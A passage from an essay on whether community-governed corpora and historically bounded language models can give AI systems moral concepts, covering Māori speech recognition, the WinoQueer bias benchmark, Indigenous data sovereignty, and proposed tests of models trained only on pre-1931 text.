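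WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

As the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, the station's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The engineers also moved to a newer kind of model, so the added data doesn't explain the whole drop.

The error rate also did not reflect the fault that mattered most to the specialists. Native speakers in the region often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. Earlier versions handled this, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, two words that make no sense together. It also mixed up *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists were willing to release it with that fault because either word was grammatical.

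Leoni and colleagues suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, because an *h* sound in English nearly always goes with the letter *h*. They added about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional speech and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages, and the problem went away. Because they made both changes together, it is unclear which one worked. The episode suggests that a dominant language can displace local usage even in a community's own model, and that people who know the local usage can notice this even when the main score is improving.

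### Test items from a queer community

A community can also supply the test for models that other people build. Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. Only the identity differs within a pair, as in "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". For models that predict text from left to right, each sentence's score is

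Σ log P(word | everything before it),

summed over the words that the two sentences share. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about queer people scores higher. The ideal is 50.

Twenty models, all now old, averaged 66.5. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 of them twice, once on about 4.1 million sentences of news about LGBTQ+ issues and once on about as many sentences from tweets. The average fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. (The paper reports average falls of 10.28 and 17.98 points, about a point too large because its table uses the wrong starting score for one model.) The team had predicted in *Towards WinoQueer* (2022) that text by queer people would work better than text about them.

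The average of 49.5 is close to the ideal of 50 because scores above and below 50 cancel out. Half of the models trained on tweets ended below 50, which means that they attached the stereotypes more readily to straight and cisgender people. The models' average distance from 50 was 16.5 points at the start, 9.2 after training on the news and 7.5 after training on the tweets. By this measure, the tweets' advantage over the news is 1.7 points, compared with 7.7 when using the average scores.

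It is also unclear how many of the tweets the community itself wrote. The researchers found them through hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, which allies also use, and nobody asked the people who had written them. Queer people therefore supplied the test items without controlling the training data. Fine-tuning helped much less with stereotypes about nonbinary and asexual people, and fine-tuning on the news articles worsened the score for asexual people. Older people and Black, Hispanic and Native Americans were under-represented among the survey's respondents.

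Later projects, such as Veloso and colleagues' slang collection and Queerbot, drew more directly on queer people's own words.

None of these results shows that a model has learned a moral concept. A model that chose between WinoQueer's sentences at random would score about 50. Testing whether a model can recognize prejudice would require descriptions of actual cases. The survey would be a good source, since its respondents said what had harmed them.

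### Does the corpus carry the concepts?

A community's corpus can close a conceptual gap in a model only if it includes people using the concept and the model learns to apply it. The phrases that volunteers read aloud for Kōrero Māori may not help much with this. A model learns from them how Māori sounds, but scripted reading does not show how speakers argue over who wronged whom. Interviews with elders in the station's archive are much more promising.

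Curation can also remove material the model needs. Te Hiku Media's specialists can take out offensive or unsuitable material before training, which is reasonable for a public broadcaster, but a human curator could discard testimony about a wrong just as an automatic filter does. The advantage of a human curator is that local people can argue with them.

A model can be fluent in a language without understanding its moral concepts. A speech model could transcribe every word of Hana's grandmother's interview and be no help in explaining why the sale was wrong. Te Hiku Media's published results measure transcription. First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), a project at Simon Fraser University in Canada, has similar aims. According to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026), it is working with the Gwich'in, the Kwakwaka'wakw and the Makah in North America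 and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Each community leads the writing of a language course and curates recordings with matching text, and the project will then train models on pronunciation, word structure and speech recognition. These aims are worthwhile, but achieving them would not show that a model understood the communities' moral ideas.

AfriNORM and *Disability Across Cultures* come closer to testing moral concepts, but neither varied who controlled the training text. Nobody seems to have tested a model's moral concepts before and after training it on a corpus that a community built and governs.

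Such a test could adapt the comparison proposed for isiZulu by training one copy of a model on the archive and another on translated text. Each copy would then respond to two stories, one in which the nephew sells the cloak on his own authority and one in which he lends it to a museum after his relatives have agreed. Neither story would use the word *kaitiakitanga*, and Māori speakers would judge the responses.

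A corpus can also help people directly. Te Hiku Media reports that 84 per cent of the members of the five iwi live outside the Far North. In an earlier project, it transcribed interviews with elders, tagged phrases particular to the region and explained local idioms. A searchable archive would let Hana, in Auckland, find her grandmother's interview and learn the concept from it. At present, the corpus seems more likely to close a gap in this way, which does not require any model to understand the concept.

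The small size of community corpora is another difficulty. At 150 words a minute, 5,000 hours of speech comes to 45 million words. That would be about one word in 22,000 of a trillion-word pretraining corpus, and would probably have little effect on a general model's ordinary answers. The same speech could matter much more in fine-tuning, or in a collection that a chatbot searches before it replies.

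### Withholding and releasing

If the station keeps the interview to itself, general chatbots can't learn from it, and they will keep answering questions about guardianship using whatever other people have put online. Many of the people asking will be Māori. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* also acknowledges that people who hide knowledge to protect it may end up hiding it from their own descendants.

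Releasing it carries the opposite risk, that wider use can narrow the meaning of a community's concepts. Because of the most prominent official use of the word *kaitiakitanga*, in New Zealand's Resource Management Act of 1991, people often think it is about conserving natural resources. In Māori usage it also concerns relationships with ancestors and gods, and the station applies it to recordings.

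A general model might similarly learn from the grandmother's story that Māori people disapprove of selling cloaks, but lose the family relationships that made this particular sale wrong. The Māori technologist Amber Craig fears that companies will then sell such knowledge back to the people it came from, "on the promise of being able to tell us about our matauranga", or Māori knowledge (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Someone with no elder left to ask would find it hard to spot a mistake in that knowledge.

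Better records would help a little. Native Nations Institute's *The World's First Indigenous Data Standard* introduces a new technical standard for documenting where Indigenous data came from. A careful developer could use these records to decide what to leave out. But ordinary pretraining doesn't record the source of each thing a model learns, so a user might never see where an answer came from.

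The dilemma doesn't arise for every concept, because outsiders don't need to understand all of them. A community may have an interest in keeping its ceremonies opaque to outsiders, and then it isn't wronged if a chatbot can't explain them. The hard cases are concepts that people need outsiders to understand, as Hana would if she had to persuade a court that the cloak was never her cousin's to sell. For these, her community could publish explanations and invented cases while keeping the recordings to itself. The invented cases would be less detailed than real testimony, but they would include the context that their writers thought essential.

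A community could also limit what it shares by keeping a collection on its own computers and letting a chatbot search it. The chatbot would show each passage with its speaker, its occasion and any restrictions. The community could later withdraw a passage, which is much harder once a model has trained on it. It could also build its own tools. The Indigenous Data Alliance's *It's Never Going To Be A Non-Issue* (2026) recommends offline models and smaller language models built on community-controlled data, and BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) describes participants in a Montréal training programme who designed their tools to run locally. Such tools protect the data well, but they would not help a court clerk who consults an ordinary chatbot.

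Māori speakers could write private tests for that chatbot, using stories like the two about the cloak, and publish the scores without releasing the stories for training. The company that runs the chatbot would have to agree not to keep the stories, or the speakers would have to write new ones for each test.

### The cost of the work

Transcribing an hour of audio by hand can take up to 40 hours, SFU News reports, and only someone proficient in the language can do it. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media lists 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from broadcasts since late 2014 in his slides for *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022). At 40 hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing it all would take one person more than 70 years of full-time work. FLAIR's co-founder Caroline Running Wolf says that some communities have only five speakers left, or no first-language speakers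 at all. In such communities, the people who could transcribe recordings are also the only people who could teach the language to children.

Te Hiku Media paid for its research partly with government grants and partly with money from a treaty claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G phones. Few other communities have both thirty years of recordings and such a claim. Others depend on gifts, such as the year of hosting and computing power that a Wellington company donated for a Māori voice model, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

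International bodies have begun to help, but so far they have offered little money. UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, held a meeting in New York on 22 September 2026 about data commons, in which a community sets shared rules for access to its data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) points out that the meeting produced no binding framework, and that it brought together a technology company and communities whose data such companies want. The same three organizations run an incubator for five or six Indigenous-led projects. Its application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, offers six months of training and mentoring and promises that the partners will not collect data about Indigenous communities. Participants will finish with a proposal to show to funders, but will still need to find money to pay transcribers.

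### Who speaks for the community?

No single body can consent on behalf of all Māori. Te Hiku Media answers to five iwi (tribes). Three other iwi will probably be the guardians of the voice model, because the woman whose voice it reproduces belongs to them, and its developer thinks they have a better claim to it than his university does. Read literally, Te Hiku Media's ban on building datasets with Kaituhi means that other iwi would also need its permission to do so.

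Māori technologists also differ in emphasis. Craig wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands, and people at her marae are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it there. Dan Te Whenua Walker, in Tukaki's *Who Owns the Future?* (2026), wants Māori and other Indigenous communities to help shape AI, not just consume it. These views are compatible unless a developer requires communities to hand over recordings in order to help shape its model.

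The existing rules deal better with outsiders than with disagreements among members. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* give authority to "Indigenous peoples and governing bodies", which leaves open what happens when the two disagree. The incubator requires proof of community support from outsiders but not from applicants who identify as Indigenous. Stricter rules might not solve this. Verhulst, Harris and colleagues warn in *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that one-size-fits-all governance can become a way to apply pressure from above.

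The most serious disagreements are about the concepts themselves. Any community can marginalize some of its own members, and those who control its corpus may be people whose conduct a new concept would condemn. They could leave out a woman's account of a respected man's violence and sincerely believe they were protecting the community. Abby Stein found words for her experience only by searching outside the community she grew up in, and a corpus controlled by that community's leaders would presumably not have contained those words.

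This is a reason to let members add accounts that their leaders dislike to the corpus, and to require curators to explain why they reject a submission. The case for leaving the decision to a technology company is weaker, because the company knows less about the people involved and doesn't answer to them. But a woman whose elders reject her complaint needs somewhere else to take it, and for some women that will be a general chatbot.

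## Wrongs that no one has named yet

A community's archive and a general chatbot have the same limitation, since both depend on what people have already said. Some serious wrongs may have no name in any community. The argument that language models will miss them has three premises:

1. Every past society committed serious wrongs that it could not name.
2. Ours probably does too.
3. A system that learns its values from present usage learns only present concepts.

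If all three are true, a model trained on today's text will overlook some of what our descendants will hold against us.

### How likely is an unnoticed wrong?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) defends something close to the first two premises. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that implicates many members of a society, as slavery did, and gives two arguments that we are probably in the middle of one.

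The inductive argument is that almost every other society had terrible moral blind spots, and that many of the people responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

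The disjunctive argument is that there are many ways to be badly wrong. Suppose someone considers fifteen practices and is 95 per cent sure of each one that it is not a catastrophe. If the questions are independent, she should be only about 46 per cent sure (0.95¹⁵) that none of the practices is a catastrophe.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If no two of the practices could both be catastrophic, her confidence should fall to 25 per cent. Williams expects many of the possible mistakes to exclude each other, since a society can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if her fifteen judgements all rest on one way of thinking about morality, they may all be right or all be wrong, and her confidence could stay close to 95 per cent.

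Neither argument quite supports the first premise. Most of Williams's examples, such as abortion, prisons, farm animals and world poverty, already have names and campaigners, and any current model can discuss them. They show that we may be wrong about familiar questions. The limit argument depends on what Williams calls a "genuine blind spot", an issue that nobody has raised. His example is the possibility that each human brain contains a second conscious mind that takes orders from the first and that we have done nothing to help.

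The historical record has a similar weakness. It is very good evidence that powerful groups overlook wrongs, but weaker evidence that nobody at the time could name them. Enslaved people in Rome, for example, did not need a new word to know that slavery wronged them. Their owners failed to listen, which is closer to wilful hermeneutical ignorance than to a missing concept. A model that has learned from the complaints of today's powerless groups may already have the concepts for much of what the majority overlooks.

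### What people write before there is a name

The third premise is also doubtful because present usage includes much more than names. Before 1975 there were resignation letters, rejected benefit claims, diaries, and doctors' notes about pain with no apparent cause, and some of them described what people would soon call sexual harassment.

Fürst (2023), in *Closing the Conceptual Gap in Epistemic Injustice*, explains how a person can have a concept of an experience before having a word for it. Someone who has an experience and pays attention to it acquires a phenomenal concept, which picks out the experience by what it is like. Carmita Wood could have had such a concept and recognized the feeling each time the professor came near her. But she could not pass the concept on to an official, because only someone who has had the experience can have it.

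Fürst describes two steps from there to a concept that anyone can use. First, the person compares her experience with others that her listener knows, and describes the behaviour that causes it. If the listener replies that the same thing happened to her, they share a concept of the experience that such behaviour typically causes in people like them. Second, they try out existing words, which at Cornell included "exploitation", "coercion" and "intimidation". Each word highlights some aspect of the experience, such as the difference in power in the case of "exploitation", and the women can reject any word that doesn't match what they remember. This gives them a public concept, which people can learn without having had the experience.

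A language model presumably can't begin, as Wood did, from its own experience of having a boss. It could still help with the later steps, because people's comparisons and descriptions are often in writing. It could also bring together accounts by people who never met. Suppose thousands of letters follow the same course: a woman turns down her supervisor's advances, he starts to find fault with her work, and she resigns for "personal reasons". A model that represents this sequence will predict the next sentence better than one that doesn't, so pretraining favors learning the pattern even though the pattern has no name.

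But the model could represent the pattern internally and still write "personal reasons" until somebody asked it what the letters had in common.

A model could also group the letters badly. Fürst warns that describing only the behaviour, as in "he tried to kiss me", leaves out the threat and unease, so a listener may mistake it for flirting. A model that sorted accounts only by what happened might group harassment with courtship. To avoid this, it would need accounts that include how the behaviour felt, but people who doubt that their feelings are worth mentioning tend to leave them out.

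Some victims, such as pigs and infants, leave no accounts of what was done to them, and Williams's second mind wouldn't either. For these wrongs, a model has only what other people chose to record, so the third premise is much harder to reject.

### A test that history allows

Researchers could test whether a model can anticipate a moral concept by training it only on text written before the concept had a name. They would then give it episodes that people later grouped under that name and see whether it also groups them together.

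In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest this kind of test for inventions. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) and learned from 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) of pre-1931 English. They ask whether such a model could arrive at ideas that came soon afterwards, like those in Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

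A moral version could use "genocide", which the lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined in 1944. Researchers might collect twelve accounts of mass killing from before 1931, six of them describing events that historians now call genocide, and ask the model to divide them into two groups of six. There are 462 ways to do this, so the model would rarely succeed by guessing. The six accounts of genocide would have to come from different continents, and the other six would have to include battles and reprisals involving the same peoples. Otherwise the model could succeed by sorting on geography.

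Even a clear success would need careful interpretation. The American ambassador in Constantinople wrote of "race extermination" in 1915, so the model might have learned most of the concept from people who had it before Lemkin named it. The researchers would also choose the twelve accounts knowing the right answer. A harder test would give the model thousands of accounts, let it propose its own groups, and count how many of those groups people later named and how many they never named.

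Sexual harassment would be harder to study, because the training text would have to run to 1974. Talkie's training text ends at the close of 1930 because American works up to that date are out of copyright.

### What the historical models can do so far

Researchers have mostly tested these models on events and language. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They measured how much descriptions of 2,344 historical events surprised it, using

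bits per byte = −ln P(description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the description. Surprise began to rise around the cut-off year and stayed higher for later events, while a modern model showed no such rise.

When asked, the model could also give both the older and the newer senses of words whose meanings industrialization had changed. But those changes happened before 1913, so the model could learn them from its training text.

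Levine and colleagues report a small sign that talkie can go beyond its training text. They gave it a few examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example, so this is a long way from forming a new moral concept.

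The models are also weak. When asked about events from before its cut-off, the best version of TypewriterLM gave a correct account and the right year for 6.2 per cent of them, and talkie did so for 34.5 per cent. If either model failed to group the six genocides, the cause might be this general weakness. Researchers could check by asking it to group episodes of piracy or perjury, which already had names in 1913. If it failed at those too, its failure on the genocides would not be evidence about moral discovery.

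A current model told to answer as if it were 1930 has still learned about what happened later. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. Kimi K3 may therefore be a poor substitute for talkie, even though it scored much higher on *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. On questions with a missing passage to fill in, Kimi K3 scored 85.7 and the conversational version of talkie scored 6.3.

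The old text has its own bias, towards well-off people. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, and only 0.07 per cent comes from the Proceedings of the Old Bailey, in which ordinary people told London's criminal court what had happened to them. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* observes that talkie's personas, which include "Physician" and "Gentleman", resemble the well-off people who got into print. It also expresses the hope that later projects will recover the voices of women and others whom print excluded. The newspapers and case law in talkie's training text should reduce this bias somewhat.

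### Later knowledge leaking in

A historical model might also pass the test because its training text includes documents from after the cut-off that describe the concept it is supposed to discover.

Luo and colleagues filtered their text carefully, but information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 still reached their model. They traced the leak to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. Library records listed only the starting year, so the filter let later volumes through. An earlier version of talkie could list Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal laws, and the current version has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its training data may therefore have included text about the events that led people to adopt the word "genocide".

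Editors also add to old texts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, mentions another project whose training text was meant to predate 1424. That project's author later found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19 per cent of the documents.

Further training can introduce modern attitudes even when the original training text contains none. To make talkie a better conversation partner, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and they accept that this inevitably influenced its behaviour. After this training, one version wrote in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited every answer in their tuning data to words from a passage written before 1913, plus a few function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the original instructions for those answers, and another model chose which answers to keep, so present-day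 taste could still have had some effect.

Testing a model before any of this further training would avoid the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on Polish text from before 1918, notes that such a model only continues text, so the tests have to suit this. Researchers could give the model the beginning of a sentence that compares two killings and measure which comparison it gives a higher probability.

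The leaks look tiny by the usual measure. Talkie's answers showed some knowledge of 0.9 per cent of the later events it was asked about, or about nine out of 1,025. But questions about events don't detect leaked values, and Luo and colleagues say that later social values would be difficult to find. Researchers could estimate the danger by leaking documents on purpose. They could train several copies of a model, adding ten, a hundred or a thousand later documents about genocide to the training data of each, and see how many it takes before the model groups the killings correctly. If it took a thousand, a few stray journals would matter less.

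### Nine centuries of moral change

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to teach models how values change over time. The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. For each century, they further trained a small and a large version of Llama 3 on that century's text. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of each period. The researchers used 5,104 questions to measure each model on 19 dimensions, such as which moral rule it favours when two conflict.

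An AI assistant then learns from the preferences of each stand-in, century by century. One task scores how closely the assistant's values follow those of the current century. A second, Predict, gives more credit for being close to the values of later centuries. In the third, Coevolve, the assistant's output also trains the stand-in for humanity, and the score depends on whether the stand-in ends up closer to humanity's actual later values.

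The simplest method aligns the assistant with each century in turn. The alternatives project the trend forward. One of them assumes that preferences keep changing at a steady rate,

x(next) = 2x(now) − x(before),

so if support for some answer rose from 30 to 40 per cent over a century, it expects 50 per cent in the next century and 60 per cent in the one after that. The table gives the better result for each method, with and without a separate reward model to score answers. Higher is better, but scores on different tasks are not comparable.

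| Method | Predict, with reward model | Predict, without | Coevolve, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the present | 23.3 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Project one century ahead | 27.2 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Project two centuries ahead | 29.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

The method that made no predictions scored highest for prediction. Projecting two centuries ahead did best on Coevolve, but Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also acknowledge that their stand-ins have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. One likely reason is that Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, so even the thirteenth-century model started with modern ideas. Over 99 per cent of the historical text is in English.

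The 19 fixed dimensions are a more basic problem for wrongs without a name. They come largely from modern questionnaires about morality and worldviews. A method that projects answers forward can predict that people will care more about fairness or less about authority. It couldn't have predicted "sexual harassment" in 1970, because no question mentioned it and there was no trend to extend.

### Letting a model propose a concept

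Kay and colleagues suggest a more direct role for generative AI. A chatbot could offer alternative interpretations of someone's experience, find similar accounts in history, or pass on similar experiences from other users who had agreed to share them. It could also simulate other people's experiences and help users express things that are hard to put into words. Kay and colleagues say these conversations are no substitute for people meeting and organizing. They have not tested the proposal.

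Passing on other users' accounts seems the most promising of these ideas, because it would let strangers discover what they have in common, as Lin Farley's students did. But it could endanger someone like Nadia, whose husband might recognize her story.

Kay and colleagues also argue that models are somewhat "alien" because their senses and kind of experience differ from ours, which makes them less likely to follow our existing interpretations. They are referring mainly to models before preference tuning. Their argument gives a reason to expect some unfamiliar groupings, but no reason to think those groupings will be good.

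Suppose a model sorts 100,000 complaints to clinics, schools and housing offices. It finds 300 in which someone had to retell a painful story each time a new official took over the case, and it proposes the name "forced retelling". This might be a real wrong that each office has treated as an ordinary delay. Or the model might have invented a category, since any large set of complaints contains 300 that share something.

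The researchers can first ask the 300 people whether "forced retelling" describes what happened to them. Because people can easily recognize themselves in a vague description, the researchers should also show them a false category, made by giving a plausible name and description to 300 complaints picked at random. If 70 per cent say that "forced retelling" fits and 65 per cent say that the false category does, their agreement is very weak evidence for the category.

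Better evidence would be a correct prediction about something the model did not use to form the group. For instance, it might predict that people who had to repeat their stories abandoned valid claims more often than people who waited just as long but dealt with one official. If they did, that would show that the retelling itself does harm, which hiring more staff to shorten the queue would not prevent.

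None of this would prove that forced retelling is wrong. Some repetition may be necessary, because a new official who relies on an old file may copy its mistakes. Someone would still have to argue that the offices could reasonably spare people the pain and had a duty to do so.

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether such an argument discovers a wrong or helps to create one. Williams writes for moral realists, who think that moral facts don't depend on what anyone believes. For them, forced retelling was either wrong all along or never wrong. Relativists think that wrongness depends on a society's own standards. They would reject the first premise of the limit argument as it stands, because the Romans broke our rules but not their own.

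The dispute makes less practical difference than it seems to. The pain and the abandoned claims exist whatever anyone calls the complaints, as Wood's arm pain did in 1974. If the officials already believed in treating people considerately and had not noticed what they were doing, a relativist can also say that they were breaking their own standards. The evidence and argument needed to show this are much the same on both views.

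The two views differ when a society would see nothing wrong even after hearing every complaint and knowing all the facts. A realist can still say the society is mistaken. But a model trained on that society's text would have little evidence of the mistake, and nobody there would accept its proposal.

### Keeping moral language where it is

Models might also make people less likely to find new concepts themselves. Qiu and colleagues call this kind of problem value lock-in. AI systems learn people's current beliefs, including mistaken ones, and then reinforce them in users. Preference tuning doesn't prevent this, because raters share the blind spots of their time.

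Lock-in requires that models influence what people think, and there is some evidence that they do. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, in which writing with an opinionated model's help affected people's views. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict how that model would judge morally contested situations. People tend to believe that morality has declined, but those who had talked to talkie became less inclined to believe this than those who had talked to GPT-5.5.

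This is evidence of influence but not of lock-in, because the conversation with a model loosened a common assumption. The two models differ in much more than their dates, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment can't show that talkie's historical outlook caused the change. *ProgressGym* includes the full loop between people and machines, but only in a simulation where one model stands in for humanity. Its main results include no simulated history without an assistant, so they don't show how much the assistant held people back.

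Models may not keep moral vocabulary from changing, because developers replace them often and a chatbot that can search the web may find a new term soon after people publish it. A model that lags a year behind its users would slow the spread of a word but not stop it. Dictionaries and laws have usually lagged much further behind.

More seriously, people might stop looking for the word. The women at Cornell kept searching because the phrases they had did not seem right. A fluent chatbot might have told each of them that she had a workplace conflict and given her sensible advice, and that might have been enough to keep her from the meeting. Nobody would notice the loss, because there is no way to count concepts that people never formed.

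An experiment could help measure how talking to a chatbot affects people's ability to name a shared wrong. Researchers could recruit groups of people who share a complaint that has no accepted name, such as having to retell their stories to one official after another. In half the groups, each person would discuss the complaint with a chatbot before the group met. The researchers would then compare how many new distinctions and names the groups produced, and whether strangers found them useful for understanding similar cases. It would be worrying if the groups that had used the chatbot mostly repeated its phrases.

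Williams thinks that a society which is probably doing something terrible should treat intellectual progress as urgent and stay flexible enough to change course quickly. An office that uses a model to sort complaints could follow this advice with little effort by keeping the original words. If New York's Department of Labor had recorded claimants' full explanations in 1974, and not just that their reasons were "personal", someone could have searched the records in 1975 and found other claimants with the same complaint.
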